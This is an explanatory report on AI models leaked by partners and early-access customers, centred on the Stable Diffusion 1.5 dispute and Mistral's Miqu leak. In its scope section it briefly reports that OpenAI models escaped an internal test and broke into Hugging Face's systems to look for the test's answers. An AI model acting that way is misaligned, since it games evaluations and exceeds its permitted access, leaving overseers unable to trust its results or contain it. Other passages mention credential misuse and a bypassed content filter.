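# Unauthorized model releases by partners and early-access customers

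## What is an unauthorized release by a partner or customer?

An unauthorized release by a partner or customer happens when someone who lawfully received an AI model, or access to one, makes it available to people the developer had not approved. This could be a company that helped build the model, a business testing it before launch, a university researcher or a contractor's employee. In early 2024, for example, a language model appeared online under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The customer already had a copy, so the leak did not require breaking into Mistral's computers.

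### What the outsider holds

An AI model is stored as one or more files of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model combines them arithmetically with the user's input. Developers save the weights at several points in training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two versions of a popular image generator, are checkpoints.

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer, study it, copy it, and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Websites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept the file can upload it elsewhere.

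A developer can deliver the weights, which means giving the outsider this file, or keep the file and offer hosted access. With hosted access, the outsider sends requests over the internet to a model running on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and receives only the answers. Each request carries a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to the server that the sender has permission. *Taylor Unswift* (2024), a paper on protecting released models, points out that users who hold such keys never see the weights. Hosted access ranges from a chat app to an interface through which customers can adapt the model to their own data. In every case, the developer can end the outsider's use of the model by cancelling the credential.

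A developer cannot switch off access to a file on somebody else's disk. Instead, the holder is restrained by a licence, a set of legal terms. A research licence, for example, may let approved people use the weights for research but not sell them or pass them on. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) note that such terms are convenient because the developer has to vet each user only once, but that in practice the terms often do little to prevent unauthorized use or distribution.

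### How large the file is

A leak of weights requires someone to move the file, so its size matters. The sum is simple: multiply the number of weights by the bits that store each one. Eight bits make a byte and a billion bytes make a gigabyte (GB), the convention that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) follows in its own worked example. Developers typically distribute language models at 16 bits per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, which was Miqu's size:

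- at 16 bits: 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB
- at 4 bits: 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB

Going from 16 bits to 4 is a form of quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits and therefore less precisely. Over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second, the larger file takes just over three hours to transfer and the smaller one about 47 minutes. The smaller file also fits on a cheap USB stick.

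Real files in common "4-bit" formats are somewhat bigger than the sum predicts because, as *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) explains, these formats keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) lists Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights as 54 GB at 16 bits and 14.1 GB at 4 bits, compared with the 13.5 GB that the sum predicts at 4 bits.

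The loss of quality can be small. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on finding facts in patient records. At 4 bits, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1%, while its peak memory use, which includes working space on top of the weights, fell from 148.2 GB to 53.6 GB. Oddly, an 8-bit version of the same model scored only 65.1%, so the result depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. Still, someone who gets a quantized copy may well have most of the original's abilities.

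*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) described weights files as usually under 256 GB, small enough to share easily and without a trace. The largest models are now bigger. GLM-5.1, an open model with 754 billion weights, takes about 1,500 GB at 16 bits per weight, which still fits on one consumer hard drive. Running such a model is much harder than storing it because it needs far more memory than a home computer has, so a leak of this size would mostly benefit people with access to powerful hardware.

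### Who gets a model early, and why

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from August 2022, shows how many outsiders can be involved before a model's public release. Co-developers Patrick Esser of Runway, a creative software company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had led the work. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, would host the files and supply them to approved applicants. More than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and Stability AI wrote that their output was helping it prepare the public release.

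Developers give customers early access to models to win their business. Mensch said that Mistral had retrained the model behind Miqu to start working quickly with a few selected customers. A hosting company brings in customers that the developer could not easily reach alone. In an interview with the investor Elad Gil (Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*), Mensch said that many large firms struggle to buy from a new software supplier because each purchase requires procurement and a risk assessment. When Mistral offered a model through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, it gained about 1,000 customers almost at once.

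Contractors do work that the developer outsources, such as evaluating models. Early access is sometimes itself a safety measure. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

Developers differ in how much access they give partners and customers. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only with Microsoft and gave everyone else hosted access, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

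The number of approved organisations understates the exposure, because each approved company decides which of its staff get access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak was close to inevitable. His figure is an estimate. Gipiškis and colleagues add that the source of a leak becomes harder to find as more people gain access.

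### Where the subject ends

The definition at the head of this section is close to one in the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, which describes developers giving weights to testers, researchers and early-access businesses, and some of these recipients then sharing them without permission. Their entry is about weights, but the definition here also covers access, because a stranger with a working password can use the model without having the file. European law offers no ready definition. *Recital 115*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, lists accidental leakage, unauthorized releases, unauthorized access and model theft as matters for a developer's security planning, but defines none of them.

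Theft by hackers falls outside the subject because a thief never had permission. It is a large field of its own. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, about a study that the security company's chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and considers attackers from petty criminals to states. In practice the distinction can blur, as it does with Mythos. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a private online group got access with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. But the group also guessed where the model was, using information that hackers had earlier taken from another company. If the contractor's permission did not extend to Mythos, the episode looks much like a break-in. It is included here because the group used a credential that someone outside Anthropic lawfully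 held.

Leaks by the developer's own staff are also a separate matter, because an employer has powers over its employees that it lacks over another firm's. In one such leak in 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key on the code-sharing site GitHub that for two months could have let anyone query the company's private models, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found. A second xAI key, which Marko Elez published that July, is harder to classify. Elez was then working at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, but CPO Magazine describes him as a longtime employee of Musk's companies. He counts as an outsider only if he is classified by his government job.

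In an official open release, the developer itself decides to publish the weights. To outsiders, this may look identical to a leak. Before Mensch commented, some users suspected that Mistral had released Miqu deliberately, since it was known for releasing models with little notice.

Distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is also outside this subject. A customer who does this may well breach the terms of service, but the result is a new model with its own weights, and no one else has gained the original. The subject also excludes careless talk about how a developer trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that such know-how, unlike weights, generally does not exist as a single digital object, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on.

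Finally, a model can act outside the environment its developer set for it without anyone releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. No outsider received a model or a key in that incident.

It can be hard to say whether a release was unauthorized when the parties disagree about who had the right to approve it. When Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, Stability AI objected, but Runway said it had the right to publish. If Runway was correct, the release was not unauthorized.

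### Two distinctions

The most important distinction is whether the release exposed the model's weights or only access to the model. The developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and the safeguards that ran on its servers do not apply to copies run elsewhere. If only access leaks, the developer can still monitor how people use the model, filter its answers and cancel the credential.

The developer has to notice the unauthorized access before it can cancel the credential. The key that Elez published gave access to more than four dozen xAI models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). CPO Magazine reported that he quickly took the key off the page, but it still worked the day after he was told of the mistake. Bloomberg reported that the Mythos group gained access on the day of the announcement and still had it about two weeks later. Cancelling a credential also doesn't undo anything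 that unauthorized users have already done with the model.

Cases also differ in whether the releaser knowingly broke a restriction. Some releasers claimed a right to publish, and those disputes are about ownership and what the parties had agreed. Others knew of a restriction and broke it. A clearer contract would have changed little in those cases, and the developer has to rely on the releaser's fear of being identified or on limits to what one person can take. Threats can't deter someone who publishes a key by accident, so only technical precautions help, such as keys that expire quickly.

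The table classifies releases by conduct because motives are hard to establish from outside. Mensch called the customer's employee "over-enthusiastic", which may be a kind description. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta was giving to researchers case by case in early 2023. None of the main cases involves an outsider releasing weights by accident.

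| Case | Who released it | What got out | Where the releaser stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Runway, a co-developer | Weights | Claimed a right |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Unidentified, presumably someone with research access | Weights | Broke a known restriction |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Employee of an early-access customer | Weights, quantized | Broke a known restriction |
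| Sora, OpenAI's video generator, November 2024 | Artists testing it, as a protest | Access | Broke a known restriction |
| xAI's models, July 2025 | Marko Elez, a government employee with ties to xAI's owner | Access | Made a mistake |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's worker and an online group, by press accounts | Access | Broke a known restriction |

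## Did Runway have the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5?

Runway probably had the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5, though no court has ruled on the question. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion, called Runway's upload of version 1.5 a leak but soon withdrew the complaint. Some of the best evidence about who could release the model emerged three years later, in a copyright trial where version 1.5 was no longer at issue, and most of that evidence favours Runway.

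### Who made Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, which Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and colleagues described in a December 2021 paper. An ordinary diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, guided by the user's text. Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computing, so a latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end. Stable Diffusion compresses a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, or 48 times fewer. This saving helped the model run on a home graphics card.

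Rombach belonged to CompVis, a university research group led by Björn Ommer that moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich. Esser worked at Runway. CompVis published code and weights for an early model the day after the paper appeared, and an improved version in April 2022. Both sides in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, an English High Court case decided by Smith (2025), agreed that Stability AI had no responsibility for that model.

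Stability AI's founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, made an agreement with Rombach that let Rombach and a CompVis colleague use a large cluster of computers the company rented from Amazon. Mostaque later told users that training Stable Diffusion had taken 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, at about $4 an hour, according to Drennan's edited transcript, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. That comes to about $600,000, and would take 256 chips about 24 days. Ommer said the extra computing power and training examples had turned his group's model into one of the most powerful of its kind.

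On 22 August 2022, CompVis published checkpoints 1.1 to 1.4 on its GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Stability AI announced the release, linked to those pages, and offered 1.4 through DreamStudio, its hosted service.

Runway's model card, the description that accompanies the weights, lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 as starting from checkpoint 1.2, as 1.4 did, so 1.5 is not a continuation of 1.4 despite its number. Both were then trained further on the same selection of pictures with the same settings, 1.4 for 225,000 steps and 1.5 for 595,000, about 2.6 times as long. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of pictures.

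### The upload and the takedown request

On 17 October 2022, Stability AI announced that it had raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024, *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*). Three days later, Runway uploaded the 1.5 weights to its own Hugging Face page under the Stable Diffusion name.

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face left the files up and put a public notice on the page. In the notice, *Legal issue(s)*, employee julien-c wrote that Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, existed between Stability AI and Runway and was still waiting for a formal legal request. Meanwhile, it was flagging the model's rights as disputed, and it might disable the page later. He asked both companies to publicly explain their positions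 there.

Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, wrote that Stable Diffusion 1.5 continued research that Runway had helped create and publish, that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, and that the model was available under an open licence. He said there had been "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing used to retrain the original model.

When Valenzuela used the word "donation", which some readers took as a provocation, he was repeating CompVis's description from two months earlier. The CompVis GitHub page had thanked Stability AI for a "generous compute donation". Stability AI let that description stand and sent the public to the page in its own launch announcements.

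Stability AI's legal team then told Hugging Face that it was reversing the request, and julien-c closed the discussion with a note that didn't explain the reversal. One commenter guessed that Stability AI had misunderstood the licensing and feared bad press. Both are plausible, especially the second, given that there was a funding announcement that week. A company can drop a complaint to protect its reputation while still believing it was right.

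The name also caused resentment. One commenter called Runway's upload a "pirated copy" and said Runway should have given it another name to avoid confusion with Stability AI's official version. In a chat with Stability AI's staff on 8 August 2022, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, had suggested releasing the academic model under a different name from the commercial service. He worried that people would blame the service for offensive images made with the unfiltered model. Nobody acted on the suggestion, and by October two companies could each present a model called Stable Diffusion as the next version of their own work.

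### Why Stability AI wanted to wait

Users had been asking for 1.5 for weeks. In the session Drennan transcribed, held before Runway's upload, Mostaque gave two main reasons for the delay. The developers had asked for more time to consult on how to release image models, because of what he called edge cases of danger. He said he had not pushed for this. Stability AI was also taking over the model's online home from CompVis, which he described as having had relative independence over decisions about the model. Lawyers were checking the transfer, and he believed the process was nearly complete.

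There was also political pressure. In a letter on 22 September, Representative Anna Eshoo, whose district lay in Silicon Valley, had asked the White House's national security adviser and science office to restrict access to open image generators, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), which opposed her request. Mostaque cited the letter as a reason to release this kind of model carefully.

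In the week of the upload, Daniel Jeffries, then an executive at Stability AI, wrote publicly that the company had deliberately slowed down on 1.5 after hearing from regulators and the public that it should do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. He also accused other groups of leaking the model for publicity while avoiding responsibility for it.

Stability AI also had commercial reasons for wanting control. DreamStudio ran on Stable Diffusion, and investors had just valued the company largely on the model's success. Its safety reasons could still have been sincere. However, Mostaque's account leaves some doubt about who wanted to wait. If "the developers" included Esser, then his employer, Runway, published the model shortly after he had wanted to wait. If Mostaque meant only Stability AI's staff, the company had decided to wait without Runway's agreement.

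The reasons for caution don't determine who had the right to decide, because a company can have good reasons to hold a model back without having the power to do so.

### Who paid, who trained and who owned

To show that Runway had leaked the model, Stability AI had to show either that it owned the 1.5 weights, alone or jointly with a veto over their release, or that Runway had promised not to publish them without Stability's consent. If Runway had made that promise, ownership would hardly matter.

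Nobody disputes that Stability AI paid for the computing, but copyright normally belongs to the people who create a work, or to their employer, and a funder gets ownership only by agreement. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is unsettled. In the Getty case, Stability AI described its support for Rombach's work as a speculative investment, with no sign that it had received anything in return but goodwill. The company had a strong motive to say so, because it was trying to avoid liability for the model, and it was referring to versions 1.1 to 1.4. Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same kind of support gave the company ownership of version 1.5.

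The evidence on who did the work is more mixed. Stability AI's August announcement credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work and mentioned support from the company's own generative AI team. But PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes Ommer as saying that the company had "jumped on this wagon only later on" and had rewritten the history with help from its press department. Mostaque replied that Stability AI had repeatedly called itself a collaborator on the first release, alongside the Munich group and Runway.

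Ommer probably understated Stability AI's role. Smith read internal chat messages showing that by June 2022 the company was discussing the model's training with Rombach, Esser and the rest of CompVis, and she found that the company had been involved in development. A later staff chat suggested that it had done more than pay for computers, though she could not tell how much more. But collaborating on a model gives a company at most a share in it, and Runway was also a collaborator.

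Stability AI's better argument is that its role had changed by October. Brooks (2023), testifying for the company to the US Senate, said that it "took over the exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. If that happened before 1.5 was trained, Runway might have been publishing somebody else's work. But the timing is doubtful, because by Mostaque's own account the transfer from CompVis was still unfinished shortly before Runway's upload. A handover from CompVis to Stability AI also would not have removed any rights that Esser or Runway held unless they had agreed to it.

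Rombach's employment matters for the same reason. He joined Stability AI as head of research sometime in the autumn of 2022, after the August release. The company would have a much better claim to part of 1.5 if he did substantial work on it as an employee than if the training finished while he was still at the university. Smith did not need to date Rombach's move more exactly, and Valenzuela did not mention in his reply when the training took place.

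Runway's case is also incomplete. The licence for the August checkpoints listed the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors". Stability AI accepted and publicised the release on those terms, which is good evidence that it was not the sole owner. But the licence named Esser personally, not Runway. This may be a formality, since an employer often owns what its employees create at work. A harder problem is that Rombach and Esser may have jointly owned 1.5, in which case Runway's right to publish could depend on the country. In the United States, one joint owner of a copyright can usually license the work without asking the other, while English and German law generally require both to agree. Valenzuela credited Rombach but did not say that Rombach had approved the upload.

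### What Stability AI had promised

Much of what Mostaque had said pointed towards publication. In July 2022, a colleague asked why they should not release another checkpoint immediately. Mostaque answered in a chat that he did not trust checkpoints to proliferate before the launch, and added "after launch all good". In the autumn session he said that the new models would be released and that he did not expect the licence to change.

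When a user asked what would keep Stability AI from becoming as closed as OpenAI, he also said that its researchers and developers had contracts allowing them to publish any model they worked on, except for one person whose paperwork was still to come. "So legally, we can't stop them", he said, according to Drennan. The clause covered the company's own staff, so it gave Runway no rights. But it does make the takedown request look odd, because if Rombach was already an employee on those terms, he could apparently have uploaded 1.5 himself without breaking any rule.

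None of this amounts to permission for Runway. A plan to publish a model eventually does not settle who may publish it now, and remarks in a chat are weak evidence of a binding agreement. One commenter on the Hugging Face page supposed that Runway had agreed not to release the model. A written promise, even in an email, would have been Stability AI's strongest evidence in October 2022, but the company withdrew its request without publicly producing one.

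On balance, Runway had the better claim. Its employee was a named owner of the model that 1.5 was derived from, and Stability AI's only undisputed contribution does not normally confer ownership. That conclusion would change if a contract turned up, or if it emerged that Rombach had trained 1.5 at Stability AI and objected to the upload.

### Why the open licence does not settle the matter

Many of Runway's defenders thought ownership didn't matter, because the earlier checkpoints were already under an open licence, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M. RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence" and M for "model". The licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model without charge, including commercially, but forbids a list of harmful uses. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described it as permissive.

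A commenter in the thread that julien-c opened set out the full argument. The licence gives everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to distribute the model and its "derivatives", which it defines broadly to include any model created by transferring the patterns of the original's weights into it. Version 1.5 started from the weights of 1.2, so it is a derivative of 1.2. The commenter concluded that anyone who had a copy of 1.5 could distribute it, and that leaking it was therefore impossible.

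The premises are right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The owners of 1.2 gave the public permission to use it, build on it and share the result, so they cannot object when someone publishes a derivative. But that permission does not oblige people to publish the derivatives they make, or give the public whatever rights the maker has in the additional training. Similarly, a novelist might let anyone write and sell sequels to a book, but that would not entitle a stranger to take an unpublished sequel from its author's desk and print it.

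The commenter also assumed that the licence carried over unchanged from 1.2 to 1.5, but the CreativeML licence doesn't require this. Some software licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to use the same open terms. Under the CreativeML licence, people who modify the model can set their own terms for the modified version, as long as they pass on the restrictions against harmful use. A company could therefore train a derivative of Stable Diffusion, keep it private, and license it only to paying customers.

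The argument would also justify distributing stolen models, because it treats every later version of an open checkpoint as public property. The same commenter applied it to models from NovelAI, a company whose private code and models had recently been stolen and put online. Few of Runway's supporters would have wanted to defend the company with an argument that also excused distributing those models.

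Still, the licence helped Runway in a narrower way, because no owner of 1.2 could object to 1.5 merely for building on it. Stability AI could object only on the basis of the additional training or a separate promise, and it would have had to prove one or the other.

### What the High Court found

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" and that Stability AI had imported it into the country. Getty argued that the import happened when someone in Britain downloaded the weights.

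That made it important who had published the weights. People who used DreamStudio never received them, so for checkpoints 1.1 to 1.4 the import claim depended on the CompVis pages. Getty accepted that it would lose this part of the case if Stability AI was not responsible for those pages. Getty therefore wanted to show that Stability AI had controlled the release. Stability AI wanted to show that it had not, although three years earlier it had complained of a leak of its property.

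Getty pointed out that in June 2022 Mostaque had written to a potential backer about "our cutting edge open image model", and had told Amazon that the CompVis team was now part of Stability AI's team. Smith thought that collaborators would naturally talk this way. She gave more weight to how the release had worked in practice. CompVis had published the files on pages it controlled, and the licence listed Rombach, Esser and other contributors as the copyright owners. By linking to those pages, Stability AI had only told people where to find the model. Mostaque had also told a journalist in September 2022 that a research institute was releasing the model.

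She concluded that Stability AI was not directly liable for the release of 1.1 to 1.4 on those pages. It had helped to fund, develop and publicise the model, but had not published it there.

This supports Runway's account of the partnership, in which whoever held the weights and had led the research published them, and Stability AI provided money and publicity. But Smith decided only who had released the August checkpoints. She was not asked who among the partners owned them, so her reference to the licence is evidence on that question, not a ruling. Getty had also expressly chosen not to argue that Stability AI was jointly liable with CompVis or Runway, and that argument might have led to a closer look at the partnership. As a first-instance judgment, the decision does not bind higher courts.

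The judge made no finding on version 1.5, which Getty had originally included in the claim but later removed. The background section of the judgment describes it as a further, "unofficial" version released in or around October 2022. Not much can be read into that word, because she found that Stability AI had not published the downloadable weights of 1.1 to 1.4 either, so coming from Stability AI was not what made a version official. Version 1.5 was different because one partner published it and another objected.

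### How much harm did 1.5 add?

Version 1.5 became one of the most widely used image models, and hobbyists built a huge number of variants on it. People also used it to make child sexual abuse images. Thorn (2024), a child-protection organisation, wrote in a case study of 1.5 that people were still generating abuse material with it two years after its release.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 1,000 of those links led to verified child sexual abuse material, as Cybernetic Forests' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* recounts. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on 1.5, where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures to them. He was more cautious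 about whether this material caused the model to produce abuse images, because a model that has learned about both children and adult sexual content can combine the two, and so might produce such images without having been trained on any.

Runway removed its models from Hugging Face in August 2024, including the page at the centre of the dispute. Other users soon uploaded copies of 1.5 to the site. By then, Runway had little more ability than Stability AI to withdraw the weights.

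Runway's decision may not have caused most of this harm, because version 1.4 would have been public even if Runway had waited. Stability AI reported more than 200,000 downloads of the open model by 17 October 2022. Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, so Thiel's finding is as much a problem for 1.4 as for 1.5. The filter that blocked sexual images ran on the user's own computer after the model had produced a picture, and users quickly found out how to turn it off.

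The new version also wasn't much more capable. Mostaque himself said that 1.5 "isn't that big an improvement over 1.4". He pointed out that users could add whatever a model lacked by training it further, which took about 15 minutes on a single A100 chip with a popular technique called DreamBooth. Someone determined to make abuse images in October 2022 could already do so without 1.5.

The best argument for blaming the release is that it influenced which model people kept using, more than what they were able to do. Add-ons for an image model generally work best with the version they were made for, so a community that settles on one version builds up tools for it. On 24 November 2022, Stability AI released version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch after using an automatic detector to remove sexual images from the data. Without 1.5, more people might have moved to this filtered model.

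They might also have stayed on 1.4. One commenter on the Hugging Face page predicted that restrictions on later versions would stop people from upgrading. A longer wait alone would not have made 1.5 resemble 2.0, because 1.5 inherited what 1.2 had learned from unfiltered data. Stability AI would have had to retrain it or abandon it. Mostaque had described a period of consultation followed by a release on the same licence. The upload probably added some harm by giving people a slightly better unfiltered model to build on, but most of the danger came from the August release, which all the partners supported.

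Stability AI has since distanced itself from the early versions. *Stable Safety*, a page about the company's policies, limits one of its safety commitments to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". That wording excludes both 1.5 and 1.4, the latter of which the company launched with a public announcement and sold access to.

### The missing term

Version 2.0 shows how Stability AI could have avoided the argument. It used none of the earlier weights. Rombach now worked for the company, which published the model on its own pages and appeared on the licence as a copyright owner. A partner who published a later checkpoint without permission would have found it much harder to claim a right to do so.

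The partners could have prevented the October dispute with a sentence stating who had to approve the release of any checkpoint trained on Stability AI's computers. They would not have had to change who employed Rombach or who owned the weights.

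## How did a customer's employee leak Mistral's Miqu model?

An employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers had a copy of the model's weights, and in January 2024 an anonymous account put them on Hugging Face. Little else is public about how the leak happened. Mistral apparently left the files online and asked only for credit, although nobody disputed that it had trained Miqu. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, Runway and Stability AI had argued over who could release the model.

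### From the upload to Mistral's confirmation

The edit history of *miqu-1-70b* shows that the account miqudev created this repository, a public folder for a model, on 26 January 2024. miqudev uploaded the first file of weights the same day. VentureBeat dated the upload to about 28 January, probably because that was when an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan, a message board, and people started to notice the model. That user may or may not have been miqudev.

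The uploader left hints about where the model came from. Hugging Face's *miqu 70b* page gave the prompt format, the markers a model expects around a user's instructions, as "Mistral". It also gave the maximum text length as 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mistral's newest open model, Mixtral, had the same limit, while Llama 2, the open Meta model whose design Miqu shared, could handle about 4,000. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized".

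These clues were weak, since a hobbyist can train an open model to use Mistral's format and call it anything. The test scores were better evidence because they placed Miqu close to Mistral Medium, then the company's best model, and few organisations could have trained something that good. Mistral had not released Medium's weights, and customers could use it only through the company's hosted service, as Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts*. If Miqu was Medium, someone had leaked the weights of a model that Mistral was selling.

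Users who suspected Mistral itself of uploading Miqu had a recent precedent. On 8 December 2023, the company had released Mixtral by posting a link to an 87 GB download without explanation, and published a description three days later.

Mensch ended most of the speculation on 31 January, when he blamed the customer's employee. He wrote that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 and had finished pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, on the day it released Mistral 7B. That was 27 September 2023, so the model was about four months old.

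Mensch did not say whether the leaked model was related to Mistral Medium. Many users continued to treat it as an early version, and *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, on Hugging Face, called it "Mistral Medium Alpha". The dates are consistent with that view, because Mistral introduced its first commercial models that December, but Mensch's post only supports calling it "an old model".

### What was in the files

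miqudev offered the same model in three sizes, with labels for roughly 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. The files were 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. Miqu has about 69 billion weights, usually rounded to 70, so the true averages come to about 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits.

miqudev did not post the full 16-bit version. Mistral may have given the customer only a quantized copy, which would suit a company with modest hardware. Or the customer may have had the full model, and the employee shrank it with free software so that people could run it at home. Mensch called the leaked version "quantised (and watermarked)", which fits either story. If Mistral had delivered only a quantized copy, that choice protected the best version of the model from this leak, whether or not the company intended it to.

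### What people built from it

The leaked files were in a format for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Most tools for training a model further need the weights in a standard 16-bit format, so users converted them. The first conversion, alpindale's *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, was online by 28 January, three days before Mensch's post. Another user, 152334H, soon published *miqu-1-70b-sf*, which arranged the weights more accurately.

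Converting the weights back to 16 bits makes the file almost three times as large but does not restore the precision that quantization removed. For example, if a weight was originally 0.4137 and the quantized file stored it as the nearest available value, 0.40, the conversion writes 0.40 using 16 bits.

To check the conversion, 152334H gave the converted model and the leaked 5-bit file the same request for a piece of ornate prose. The two answers were identical for the first 22 words and then diverged. This suggests that the conversion worked reasonably well, but measuring how much quality was lost in the original quantization would require Mistral's full-precision weights.

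With a 16-bit version available, people could fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* page dates one such model to 31 January, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. The model's two makers described it as a quick experiment to see how well Miqu responded to fine-tuning.

Others merged Miqu with different models, combining their weights without further training. One method takes a kind of average of the corresponding weights in two models. Featherless AI's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* used this method to blend Miqu with a model for storytelling and role-play.

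A stranger method stacks a model's layers, which are its successive stages of calculation. Miqu has 80 layers. The recipe on Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* page runs layers 1–40, then 21–60, then 41–80, so the middle 40 layers appear twice. The result has 120 layers and 103 billion weights, all of which came from the leaked model.

The people doing this handled rights in different ways. 152334H attached a "NOMERGE" licence that forbade merging the converted weights with others. 152334H seems to have had no right to license Mistral's model, and users largely ignored the ban. Hugging Face later counted 50 merges of the conversion, along with 25 fine-tuned versions. The maker of Senku, a fine-tuned model, was more careful and offered a free licence only for the changes, according to Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* page. The 103-billion-weight model came with a credit to Mistral and a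 plea to use the company's newer, official models instead.

In a discussion on the original repository, one user asked miqudev what licence applied. Another replied that the model was proprietary by default without one, so people could not legally use it. The lack of a licence probably put off businesses more than hobbyists. A Hugging Face listing from 2024 showed 133,000 downloads of the leaked files. The site normally counts only the past month, so the total was probably higher, though one person may have downloaded them several times. At least one business, Featherless AI, which runs models for paying users, still listed 152334H's conversion in 2026.

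### How good was Miqu?

Miqu became famous because of its score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. In the original 60-question version, described in Paech's *EQ-Bench* (2023), a model reads a dialogue and predicts how intensely the characters feel various emotions. According to TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70B and Mistral 70B* (2024), a user who ran Miqu on their own computer reported a score of 83.5, second only to GPT-4.

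Another user ranked Miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. That user's post, which appears in Second State's *miqu-1-70b* (2024), also gave the programming score in the table. The table's other scores are for 152334H's conversion. "Examples" are solved problems that the tester shows the model before asking the real question.

| Test | What the tester ran | Score |
|---|---|---|
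| EQ-Bench | Miqu, on a user's own computer | 83.5 |
| HumanEval, programming problems | Miqu, version not given | about 61% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, 5 examples | 16-bit conversion | 75.49% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems, 5 examples | 16-bit conversion | 67.70% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, average of six tests including the two above | 16-bit conversion | 76.59 |
| The leaderboard's harder replacement, average of six new tests | 16-bit conversion | 28.82 |

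Paech found a correlation of 0.97 between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores, so a high EQ-Bench score was some evidence of general ability. But Miqu scored about 11 points below GPT-4 on MMLU, where OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. Both models were tested with five examples.

Small differences between these scores also meant little. 152334H ran GSM8K on the conversion, again with five examples, and got 70.43%, almost three points above the leaderboard's figure for the same weights. Senku's maker reported 84.89 on EQ-Bench, but the difference from 83.5 may be partly noise.

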